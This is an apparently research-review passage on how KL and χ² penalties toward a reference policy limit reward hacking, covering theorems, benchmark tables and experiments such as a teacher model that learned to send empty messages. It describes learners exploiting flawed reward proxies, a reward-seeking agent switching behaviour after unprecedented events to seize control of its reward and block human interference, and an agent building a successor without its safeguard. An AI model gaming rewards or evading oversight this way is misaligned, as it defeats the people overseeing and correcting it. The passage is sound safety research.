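The theorem proves that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think a fixed penalty is more likely to let both proxy reward and divergence grow, which might still bring some true gains. They are more worried about a hard KL cap, or a β that training code adjusts to hit a target divergence. Once divergence reaches the cap or target, the learner can still raise its proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it may give up some quality elsewhere to keep divergence at that level.

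Bounding the reward removes the problem but is sometimes harmful. For example, clipping the reward of an agent that trades shares would teach it to disregard rare, enormous losses that it should care about.

### How heavy the tails are in practice

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens. They also used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 short texts written by a chat model. The scores on the written texts looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores on random tokens. An outlier made Starling's scores on random tokens ambiguous.

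Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so the researchers also searched for strings that Starling scored highly. Using the best string in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by only about 0.026, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. In the glitch example, a divergence of 0.02 nats was enough to gain 1,000 points.

This is fairly good evidence that neither model has an exploit that yields an enormous reward for a small penalty. It is weaker evidence about reward models in general, and a search can cover only a tiny fraction of possible strings. Rewards from other sources, such as money, may well have heavy tails.

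Light-tailed error alone does not make the penalty safe, because the favourable theorem also requires the error to be independent of true reward. If both conditions had held in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, true reward would never have fallen. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the answers Gao's proxies overrated most were also worse than average, though heavy-tailed error in those proxies could instead explain the fall.

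In their counterexample, true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for answers more than one standard deviation from the average and noisy for the rest. Its errors are light-tailed and have no bias at any level of quality. Yet nearly all of the highest proxy scores go to middling answers with large positive errors, so selecting harder for proxy reward eventually stops finding excellent answers.

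### A proxy that correlates with true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues make a weaker assumption, requiring only that the proxy have a positive correlation r with true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the two can differ by any amount. All five of their test environments meet this condition, and in all five, training on the proxy without a penalty produces a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy.

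From this they derive a lower limit on the learner's true improvement. Write R for true reward, R̃ for the proxy, J for a policy's average reward, σ for the standard deviation of a reward under the reference, and μ for a policy's occupancy measure. Then

$$\frac{J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\tilde R}(\pi)-J_{\tilde R}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\Vert\mu_{\pi_0})}\right).$$

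The proof uses occupancy measures because a policy's return is its average reward over the places it spends time. Once both rewards are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference, the proxy is r times the true reward, plus √(1 − r²) times an error uncorrelated with the true reward. The learner gains from the error only by spending more time where the error is high. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that gain can't exceed the standard deviation of the occupancy ratio μ_π/μ_π0 under the reference, which is the square root of the χ² divergence.

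Suppose r is 0.8 and the learner raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1.25, true reward must have risen by at least 0.41 standard deviations. This guaranteed minimum falls to zero at a χ² of about 2.8, and beyond that true reward might have fallen.

The glitch example shows why χ² does better here than KL. Raising the glitch's probability from 10⁻¹² to 0.001 gives a χ² divergence of about a million. The square root of that is 1,000, the same as the gain in expected reward, so a penalty on the square root can cancel the gain, which a KL divergence of 0.02 nats was too small to do.

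Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found the worst true reward that is compatible with a given correlation. With the proxy rescaled as above and E as its average under the learner, the guaranteed improvement is

$$r\,E - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - E^2}.$$

In the example, this gives 0.5 instead of 0.41. The two limits are positive in exactly the same cases, when E is positive and E² is more than (1 − r²)χ². The revised limit therefore guarantees a larger improvement, but it rules out reward hacking only in the cases where the original already did.

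Both results assume that the learner visits only states that the reference policy also visits. They also need a value for r, which designers can't measure without some access to the true reward.

### Results in five environments

Besides the traffic simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues used a pandemic simulator whose proxy leaves out the political damage lockdowns cause. They also used the simulated insulin pump described earlier, whose proxy counts the cost of insulin instead of the patient's health, and trained a chatbot with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. Finally, they used a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy counts the tomatoes that look watered, and all of them do when the robot stands in a sprinkler.

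The table shows each type of penalty with the coefficient and divergence (KL or χ²) that gave the highest true reward. Figures are medians over five runs, and higher is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on state and action occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
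| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Equivalent | Not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every kind of penalty in the table prevented the collapse that occurred without one. But in the pandemic and insulin environments, penalties on actions gave no real improvement over the reference. The pandemic result was 0.06 better, which is no more than the variation between runs.

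Occupancy penalties outperformed the reference policy wherever they differed from action penalties. In the insulin environment, they achieved more than four fifths of the improvement from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic environment they achieved only about a ninth. Penalising only differences in the states the agent visits, not its actions, worked better in the pandemic environment. In the traffic environment, this state-only penalty with χ² divergence barely outperformed the reference policy.

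These numbers are probably better than engineers would get in practice. Liu and colleagues object that nobody can use true reward to choose the coefficient without being able to observe it. They instead chose r based on the learner's worst-case return.

They also found that learners under the occupancy penalty still visited states the reference never reached, where the theorem offers no protection. Occupancy measures can't be calculated exactly during training, so the method trains a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the two policies' experiences. The discriminator had received too few updates to detect the new states, and training it longer substantially reduced the visits. In the pandemic and insulin environments it detected no such states, which could mean that the learner avoided them or that the discriminator failed to detect them.

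### When no coefficient works

A penalty coefficient can be too weak to stop hacking or too strong to allow improvement, and sometimes no value avoids both problems. Suppose the reference earns a proxy reward of 1, a good policy earns 3 at a divergence of 2, and a hacking policy earns 10 at a divergence of 4. The penalty is λ times the divergence. After the penalty, the good policy scores higher than the reference only if λ is below 1, and higher than the hacking policy only if λ is above 3.5, so no λ works. If the hacking policy were at a divergence of 12 instead, any λ between about 0.7 and 1 would work.

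In general, when hacking earns more proxy reward than good behaviour, a suitable λ exists only if the good policy gains more proxy reward per unit of divergence. Nothing about a proxy makes this likely, since a hack may require only one unusual behaviour, while doing the job properly may require changing nearly everything the reference does.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this in four small grid worlds. In one, the agent should move a box upwards, but a faulty tile at the bottom gives 5 points each time the agent presses it. They trained the reference policy in a version without the fault, a second policy on the faulty reward, and a third on the true reward. They then looked for any λ that ranked the third policy above the other two. They used occupancy measures and turned each agent's Q-values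 into a policy in two ways. The table shows the share of ten training runs in which some λ worked.

| Grid world | Smoothly varying probabilities, KL or √χ² | Best action 95% of the time, √χ² | Best action 95% of the time, KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a box | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Behaving well when unsupervised | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Watering tomatoes | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Collecting diamonds | 0% | 0% | 0% |

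The table compares three finished policies, none of them trained under the penalty. A penalised learner might settle on a fourth policy that is better than the reference and doesn't hack. Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato robot improved a great deal under an occupancy penalty. Still, the table suggests that a penalised learner will often fall short of the best policy.

Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that needs no reference policy. Whenever a new experience brings a surprising reward, the method simulates further training with and without that experience. It scores both resulting policies by the agent's current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. An agent that already values moving the box upwards will therefore discard experiences in which the faulty tile gives a high reward.

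This method worked about as well as training on the true reward in all four grid worlds and in three simulated robot tasks, but it made the robot training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. In the tomato world, where a bucket made everything look like watered tomatoes, the agent also needed a model of the world that was unaffected by this illusion. The method replaces one need for trust with another, because the agent first has to learn its values from data that contains no hacking. Without that data, the agent hacked as much as an ordinary one.

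### Resetting the reference

In theory, periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the learner only weakens the penalty. The first round of training ends at a policy proportional to π0 · exp(r/β). The second round multiplies that by exp(r/β) again, and after k rounds the optimum is

$$\pi_k \propto \pi_0\,e^{kr/\beta},$$

which is what a single round with a penalty of β/k would give. In the earlier example with three actions, five rounds at β = 0.5 would take the suspicious action C from 0.1% to 93%, exactly as one round at β = 0.1 would.

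Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summarising forum posts, using a large reward model in place of human judgement. The table shows how often the reward model rated the learner's summary above a reference summary.

| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
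| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped in three of the four cases. For the smaller Pythia model, the researchers also trained with a range of weaker penalties, and none matched the resets. The theory describes the optimum, which real training runs evidently don't all reach. These results also fit poorly with Gao and colleagues' finding that true reward depended only on how far the learner had moved.

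Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to how sharply the proxy reward changes when the learner changes slightly. If two answers are nearly the same but the proxy scores them very differently, it is probably wrong about at least one of them. Exploits therefore tend to be sharp peaks, where a small change to the learner causes a big drop in proxy reward. Between resets, the gradient first jumped and then shrank as the learner settled in a flatter region, and the proxy's error rate on the learner's answers fell as the gradient shrank.

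They then replaced the KL penalty with a direct penalty on the size of the gradient. In the earlier comparison of three model sizes, this gave win rates of 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%, each higher than with the KL penalty. With the judge that learners could fool, it raised mathematics accuracy to 41.0% for the smaller model and 67.8% for the larger.

These gains came from no longer keeping the learner close to the original policy. Neither resets nor a gradient penalty limits how far the learner ends up from that policy, so they may protect true reward on the task while losing other behaviour that people trusted. Both methods could also fail in a broad, flat region where the proxy is wrong. Ackermann and colleagues did not encounter such a region but say it is possible.

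In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained image generators with a KL penalty applied only to images that ranked far higher on the proxy reward than on two other reward models. Penalising about 10% of the images was enough to prevent the reward hacking they saw without the penalty. This method is sensible and takes little compute, but it relies on the other reward models not sharing the proxy's flaws. They too updated the reference during training.

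### A limit on distance, not direction

Moya and colleagues show that when the reward is a program that passes or fails each answer, a penalty limits how far the learner moves from the reference but not in which direction. Suppose the reference's answers are correct 30% of the time, wrong but accepted 30% of the time, and rejected the other 40%. A learner that always answers correctly earns full reward and diverges from the reference by at least ln(1/0.3) ≈ 1.2 nats. The same is true of a learner that always gives wrong but accepted answers, so the penalty does not favour the honest learner.

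The exact optimum isn't so bad in this case, because correct and wrongly accepted answers have the same reward and so keep their original ratio. At β = 0.2, the program would accept 99.6% of the answers, and half of those would be correct.

But training doesn't have to follow that balanced route, because making one answer more likely also affects others. Moya and colleagues found that cheating can reinforce itself, because the larger its share of the accepted answers, the more it contributes to the next update. In a simple simulation that started with cheating in 10% of accepted answers, correctness rose throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start.

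The proof that regularisation can't guarantee a fix for reward hacking uses a second world in which the accepted answers that were correct are wrong, and those that were wrong are correct. The program gives the same verdicts in both worlds, so every number the training code uses is also the same. Any penalty based on those numbers therefore leads to the same updates, and if it reduces cheating in one world, it reduces correct answers in the other. The argument also covers penalties on the gradient. (If the program accepted everything, the gradient would be zero and such a penalty would do nothing.) The proof only rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible set of labels, so a penalty can still help on particular tasks, as it did in several of the experiments above.

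Outside information about correctness can separate correct answers from wrong ones that earn the same reward. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to rewrite strings of digits. Their program checked only the last two digits of each answer, and each prompt included a hint that got only those two right. After ordinary training with GRPO, the program accepted 99.4% of the answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. They then added audits, which revealed whether accepted answers were correct, and used the results to discourage wrong ones. The share of correct answers rose to 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and to 95.2% when they audited only a quarter.

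## When the reference policy is a learned copy of the trusted one

The last premise of the safety argument is that the reference policy is safe in the situations the learner reaches. This is doubtful when the reference π0 is a network trained to imitate recordings of the trusted policy τ, because π0 may match τ closely on the recordings but behave differently in situations they don't cover. Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable reward-seeking learner will exploit those differences.

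### Close to the copy, far from the original

Suppose human drivers never run a red light, and a network trained to imitate them runs 1% of them. By the usual measure this is an excellent copy, since KL(τ‖π0) = ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01 nats per light. A learner that behaves exactly like the network has a KL divergence of zero from it. But KL(π‖τ) is infinite, because the learner sometimes runs red lights and the human drivers never do.

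Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality: two towns that are each within 10 miles of a third are within 20 miles of each other. Cohen and colleagues point out that KL divergence has no such rule. However small KL(π‖π0) and KL(τ‖π0) are, KL(π‖τ) can be infinite. The gap comes from the second term of this identity:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\tau) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\tau(a)}\right].$$

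The second term measures how much the copy overestimates the trusted policy's probability of doing what the learner does. A KL penalty limits only the first term, and imitation training does little about the second. Imitation training minimises KL(τ‖π0), which heavily penalises the copy for giving too little probability to actions the trusted policy takes, but hardly penalises it for giving a little probability to actions the trusted policy never takes. Because the learner is trained to maximise reward, it will favour any overestimated actions that are high-reward.

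More recordings reduce these overestimates, but the protection grows slowly. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something not yet seen, gives 1/(n + 2) after n observations. After a million decisions, a careful copy would give an unseen action a probability of about one in a million. A learner that made that action certain would have a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the copy at that decision. Ten times as much data would add only 2.3 nats.

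### Why a careful imitator can't rule out reward-seeking

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns situations unlike any in the recordings, where more data may not help. It uses an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that could predict the demonstrator's actions. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more, and the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it watches. Its probability for each action is the weighted average of the programs' probabilities for that action. This is Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run exactly but which is a standard mathematical model of a reasoner that prefers simple explanations and never dismisses one without evidence.

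An event is *unprecedented* if it has not happened so far. One of the paper's examples of an event is that the agent's next action will probably send an email to the White House. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrator. Write a twin that makes the same predictions until event E happens, and from then on predicts that the demonstrator will seek nearly the highest possible reward.
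2. The twin is longer by some number of bits, Δ. These bits describe the event, the reward function, the level of reward to aim for and a search for a policy that reaches it. The twin's starting weight is therefore 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no recording can favour one over the other. The ratio of their weights is still 2^(−Δ) when E arrives, however long the imitator has watched.
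4. Every program has such a twin, so the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.

If π* is the reward-seeking policy, the imitator must give any sequence of actions after E at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π* gives it. Taking logarithms,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\pi_0) \le \Delta\ln 2 \approx 0.69\,\Delta \text{ nats}.$$

If Δ were 20 bits, the learner could switch to seeking reward while adding at most 13.9 nats of divergence from the reference over the rest of its life, however long that is. (The printed theorem divides Δ by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser limit that also holds.) The learner can also wait for a suitable event, copying the reference until then, which adds no divergence and leaves the whole budget for later.

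Reward-seeking counts as simple here because the program needs to contain only the search for a good plan, however elaborate the plan itself is. Whether the switch does harm depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could permanently secure maximal reward only by taking control of how people reward it and stopping them from interfering. If the only way to earn a high reward were to drive well, the same switch would be harmless.

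As data accumulates, the simple events run out, and the next unprecedented one takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new thing to happen to you in the past month with the simplest in your second month of life. But they prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This is partly because reaching a particular time is itself an event. An agent's trillionth step has never happened before, and "a trillion" takes far fewer bits to describe than most numbers of that size.

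The theorem gives an upper bound on the KL divergence needed to switch, and that bound could be large. Cohen and colleagues call the fixed part of Δ small because it covers only a search, Bayes' rule and "a few if statements". But a 125-character program, at 8 bits per character, is 1,000 bits long, which gives a bound of 693 nats. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that budgets of 10 or 20 nats would fail. It is more worrying for agents that act for a long time under a per-step budget, since 0.01 nats per step adds up to 693 nats in about 69,000 steps.

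### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. In simulated conversations between a teacher and a student, Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and the learner, a small trainable network built on top of Mixtral, wrote the teacher's. Mixtral was also the reference policy. After each student reply, a small classifier gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, and the teacher had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

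The classifier rated an empty reply as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. With a divergence limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student sent empty replies. The teacher also changed from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies and so more reward. Nearly all the divergence came early in the conversation, because once a transcript contains several empty turns, Mixtral gives high probability to another, and staying silent adds almost no divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher couldn't change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it still used nearly all the allowed divergence to move towards silence, and partly succeeded.

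The researchers then doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budgets, which halved the average divergence allowed per token. Silence was about as common as before with a budget of 10 nats and more common with 20, although it should have become rarer if a low average per token kept behaviour normal.

Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
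|---|---|---|
| Original model over the 10-nat teacher | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Original model over the 20-nat teacher | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher over the 20-nat teacher | 82.3% | 85.7% |

This is good evidence that a learner can redirect a language model into a simple, unusual pattern while staying within 10 or 20 nats of it, but weaker evidence that the learner moved further from human behaviour than from the model. Cohen and colleagues argue that it did, because 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly respond to a remark like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. That is plausible, but they had no recordings of real teachers to check. Text from the web may also include blank templates and broken transcripts, which would make empty turns less rare than they seem.

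The experiment also leaves a central step of the theorem untested. Silence is a simple behaviour, but its simplicity doesn't come from its high reward, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. It earned a high reward because of a quirk in the classifier. The teacher also didn't wait for an unprecedented event before switching. Both the reward and the copy were flawed, so the results can't separate the effects of the two flaws. Each budget had only three usable runs. The researchers discarded a fourth run at 10 nats because that teacher learned to earn much less reward, and leaving it out makes the drift at 10 nats look more reliable than it was.

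### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to use a reference that gives an action substantial probability only when there are good grounds to think the demonstrator might take it. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) had already described such an imitator. It ranks its models of the demonstrator by how probable they are, given what it has seen. A model belongs to the leading set if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every model ranked above it. For each action, the imitator uses the *lowest* probability that any leading model gives. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

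For example, suppose one leading model has the driver yielding at a junction 90% of the time and another has 80%. The imitator takes each action with the lower of the two models' probabilities, so it yields with probability 0.8, continues with probability 0.1 and asks for help with the remaining 0.1. At an unfamiliar junction where one model has the driver always yielding and the other always continuing, both minimums are zero, so the imitator always asks for help.

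As long as the true demonstrator is in the leading set, the imitator never overestimates the probability of anything the demonstrator does. The second term of the identity above can't then be positive, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\tau) \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0).$$

A learner within 10 nats of this imitator is also within 10 nats of the people it imitates, and it never does anything they would never do. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The remedy protects at least as well as anchoring to the trusted policy itself. But the earlier table of crash rates shows that even a learner within 10 nats of the trusted policy could raise the rate of an accident from one in a million episodes to 76% of them.

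Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true demonstrator stays in the leading set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the weight it had at the start. Setting α to a hundredth of w gives at least 99%. They also prove a limit on how often the imitator asks. If θ_t is its probability of asking at step t, and there are |A| possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

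The requests become rarer but don't necessarily stop. If the probability of asking fell as 1/√t, it would satisfy the limit, but there would still be about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

In practice, an imitator can need far less help than the theoretical limit suggests. In a toy example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million models of the agent to choose between. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or with roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. If every model started with the same weight, the theoretical limit would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

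The toy example had a short list of models that included the right one. For a real person, the theorem still requires a model on the list to match the person exactly, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is often unrealistic. Engineers would also have to estimate w to choose α. The computation is intractable for anything like a language model. Several separately trained networks could stand in for the leading set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, unless a strong argument shows that the networks cover every relevant possibility.

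### How many questions, and what the agent can still do

The main dispute in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), a forum post that introduced the imitator, was over how many queries it would need. One commenter proposed a hard case with N models of a person and N decisions. At most of the decisions, one wrong model differs from all the others. At one decision, the right model is the only one that differs, and all the others predict the same disastrous action. The imitator can't distinguish that decision from the rest, so it has to query at every one. The number of queries therefore grows in proportion to 1/w, and for a realistic model of a human, w would be astronomically small.

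The reply was that real data would eliminate wrong models much faster than the hard case, which eliminates them one at a time. A single paragraph of text would contradict at least half of them. The important comparison after that is between the right model's weight and the weight of models that predict well until the moment an error would do the most harm.

Another commenter sketched a method that uses this ratio. Suppose the harmful models have a combined weight of at most ε, and the right model has a weight of at least δ. If the person is predictable and chooses between two actions, the imitator can safely act whenever one action leads the other by more than ε. It then needs roughly log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ questions. With ε at 1% and δ at 0.1%, it needs about 17 questions, compared with up to 1,000 in the hard case. But the first commenter thought ε/δ might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make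 this method useless too. Nobody has a good estimate of the ratio, and it probably depends on how the imitator is built.

A different objection is that the approach gives up too much. In a LessWrong discussion of Cohen and colleagues' work, one reader argued that it works only until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another replied that if an agent can extend its idea of reward to new situations, it can probably extend its idea of normal behaviour too. The first reader answered that reward extends further, since people could reward an AI for curing malaria through steps no person would think of. Cohen and colleagues largely accept the limitation, saying their method offers "decently-superhuman performance" without catastrophe, but no route to the best possible performance.

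A third reader suggested penalising divergence at several scales, so that a summary of the conversation would have to look normal as well as each token. A long mutual silence would look odd in summary, but the idea would need a separate reference for summaries that doesn't share the first one's overestimates. If the same model were the reference for both, the extra penalty couldn't tighten a budget that already covers the whole conversation, because summarising two sets of transcripts can't increase the KL divergence between them.

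The use of Solomonoff induction is harder to assess. Cohen and colleagues defend it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and cite an argument that neural networks generalise well because they also favour short programs. If that is right, better imitators should resemble the idealised one more closely, including in being slow to rule out simple behaviour. The argument doesn't show how close today's networks are to that ideal.

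In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction. Their conclusion is consistent with the theorem. An imitator that gives a disastrous plan a probability of 2^(−Δ) will rarely carry it out, but a learner that searches for reward can make the plan common.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use the same open-mindedness as a safeguard. Their agent doesn't stay near a reference policy. It maximises reward, but hands control to a trusted mentor when its prospects look poor. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, while the agent's model of the world also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. Experience teaches the agent to expect good rewards in familiar situations. After something unprecedented, it can't rule out receiving −L from then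 on. If it gives this a probability p, its expected value is at most

$$(1-p) - pL = 1-(L+1)\,p,$$

and a mentor takes over when the value falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the reward-maximising part of the agent never causes a given kind of event before a mentor has, provided L is at least 2^(K+C), where K is the number of bits needed to describe that kind of event and C is some constant. If the mentors are short programs, it also never takes an action that all of them would always avoid, which mirrors the guarantee for anchoring to the pessimistic imitator. The agent eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor at nearly every step, and it calls on mentors less and less often.

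Each extra bit of complexity in the events the agent guards against doubles the L required, and the proven limit on safety interruptions doubles with it. The agent can't distinguish good surprises from bad ones, so it also avoids beneficial actions that no mentor has taken. It is built on Solomonoff induction and, like it, isn't computable. Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. They also note that the agent might build a successor without the safeguard, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

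### When the copy is too sure of itself

Real imitation networks can have the opposite fault and be too certain in situations unlike the demonstrations. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues studied references for robot control that output an average command μ0 and a standard deviation σ0. In the experiment described earlier, they shrank σ0 by hand, which made training unstable. They also found that ordinary imitation training shrinks σ0. In a task where a simulated hand opens a door, σ0 was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them, where it should have been greatest. Training rewards a network only for fitting the demonstrations, so nothing makes it uncertain elsewhere.

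If the learner and the reference have the same standard deviation, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0) = \frac{(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}.$$

Suppose the average commands of the agent and the copy differ by 0.5. The divergence is 0.5 nats when the standard deviation is 0.5, but 12.5 nats when it is 0.1 and 1,250 nats when it is 0.01. The gradient grows at the same rate, as 1/σ0². The penalty therefore pulls hardest towards the copy's commands where the copy has no data and its commands are little better than guesses.

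Rewarding the network for more varied actions didn't prevent the collapse, and neither did penalising large weights. Averaging several networks didn't fully prevent it, and setting a minimum variance of about 0.01 still left training unstable. A minimum keeps the divergence finite, but the reference's variance also needs to grow as the robot moves away from the demonstrations.

Rudner and colleagues therefore replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts by comparing each new state with the recorded ones. With one noiseless demonstration at distance d, and suitable units, its variance is

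$$\sigma_0^2 = 1-e^{-d^2}.$$

This value is zero at the demonstration, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and almost exactly 1 at a distance of 3. The penalty is strict near the demonstrations and loosens with distance from them.

On the door task, with 25 demonstrations and a reward only for success, the new method reached a 90% success rate within 100,000 steps of practice. The best earlier method needed four times as many steps. To check that the uncertainty was responsible, the researchers compared several references that had the same average commands and differed only in their standard deviations. Those average commands succeeded about 80% of the time on their own. With standard deviations from neural networks, the learner never exceeded 20% success and eventually got worse, but with those from the Gaussian process it reached nearly 100%. This is strong evidence that the copy's uncertainty estimates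 can matter more than the quality of its commands, at least on this task.

The method also worked with very little data. On a simulated running task, one demonstration of 1,000 steps worked as well as fifteen demonstrations. Training is slower with larger datasets because the time to evaluate the reference grows with the square of the number of recorded steps. With 15,000 steps, each round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12. This growth would make the method impractical for a reference trained on as much data as a language model.

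Loosening the penalty where the demonstrations run out helps the robot learn faster, which is what Rudner and colleagues wanted, but it is a poor way to restrain a learner. Far from the demonstrations, where the copy's standard deviation is 1, the same difference of 0.5 adds only 0.125 nats to the penalty. The penalty therefore barely restrains the robot in exactly the situations where Cohen and colleagues expect trouble. An overconfident copy would restrain it more there, but would hold it to commands that no demonstrator chose. The pessimistic imitator avoids both problems by asking for help, provided that someone is available to answer and the robot can safely wait.

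## What anchoring has done in games, driving and language models

Games are a good place to test whether an anchored agent still behaves like its reference, because millions of human moves have been recorded. Researchers can count how often the agent's preferred move matches the human's, and measure its playing strength separately.

### Chess, Go and Diplomacy

A network that imitates human players is usually weaker than the people it imitates. An agent that learns by playing itself can become far stronger than any person, but people often find its moves hard to understand. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, tried to get both strength and human-like play by adding search to an imitation network. The search looks ahead before each move and penalises departures from the network's probabilities. The network doesn't change,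 so the anchoring happens during play.

The chess and Go experiments used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores the most promising lines of play and in effect penalises KL(π0‖π). A chess network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted such players' moves 53.2% of the time, and adding search raised this to 54.3%. In Go, search raised accuracy in predicting professionals' moves from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains are small but well outside the margin of error, and the searching agents also won more than 85% of their games against the networks alone. With a much weaker anchor, accuracy in chess fell to 52.4%, below that of the network without search.

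Moderate reward-seeking therefore made the agents more like people than their reference was, probably because people also plan ahead to win and the networks had captured only part of that planning. The imperfect copy did no harm here because the agents' reward was also the players' goal.

Diplomacy is a harder test. Seven players each control a European power and give orders simultaneously, and doing well depends on cooperating with some of the others. Jacob and colleagues tested a new algorithm, piKL, on a version of the game without messages. piKL subtracts λ KL(π‖π0) from each player's expected score. For fixed opponents, the best policy is again π0 · exp(Q/λ), but all seven players are adjusting at once, so the algorithm repeats the calculation many times and averages the results.

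At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as well as the imitation network did and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in prediction accuracy. Two earlier agents trained by self-play predicted 29.1% and 37.8% of human orders. Mild anchoring did not lower the score here, probably because an agent that plays by human conventions cooperates better with human-like partners.

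The search, as well as the penalty, kept these agents near human play. It considered at most 30 likely actions per player, all drawn from the imitation network, so even the version without a penalty could rarely choose an action that a person would almost never take.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) extended the penalty to training. In self-play, each simulated player drew its λ at random, so the agents, called Diplodocus, trained against a mix of very human-like players and less constrained ones. The researchers ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, so an equal share of the score would be 14.3%. The people knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was.

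| Agent | Use of human play in training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a penalty towards human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with some players almost unpenalised | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learned the best reply to an imitation network | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

Each agent's score has a standard error of about 4 points or less, so the tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus was better than the best people or even clearly better than BRBot. But three expert players, who judged the games without knowing which player was which, all picked one of the two Diplodocus agents as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

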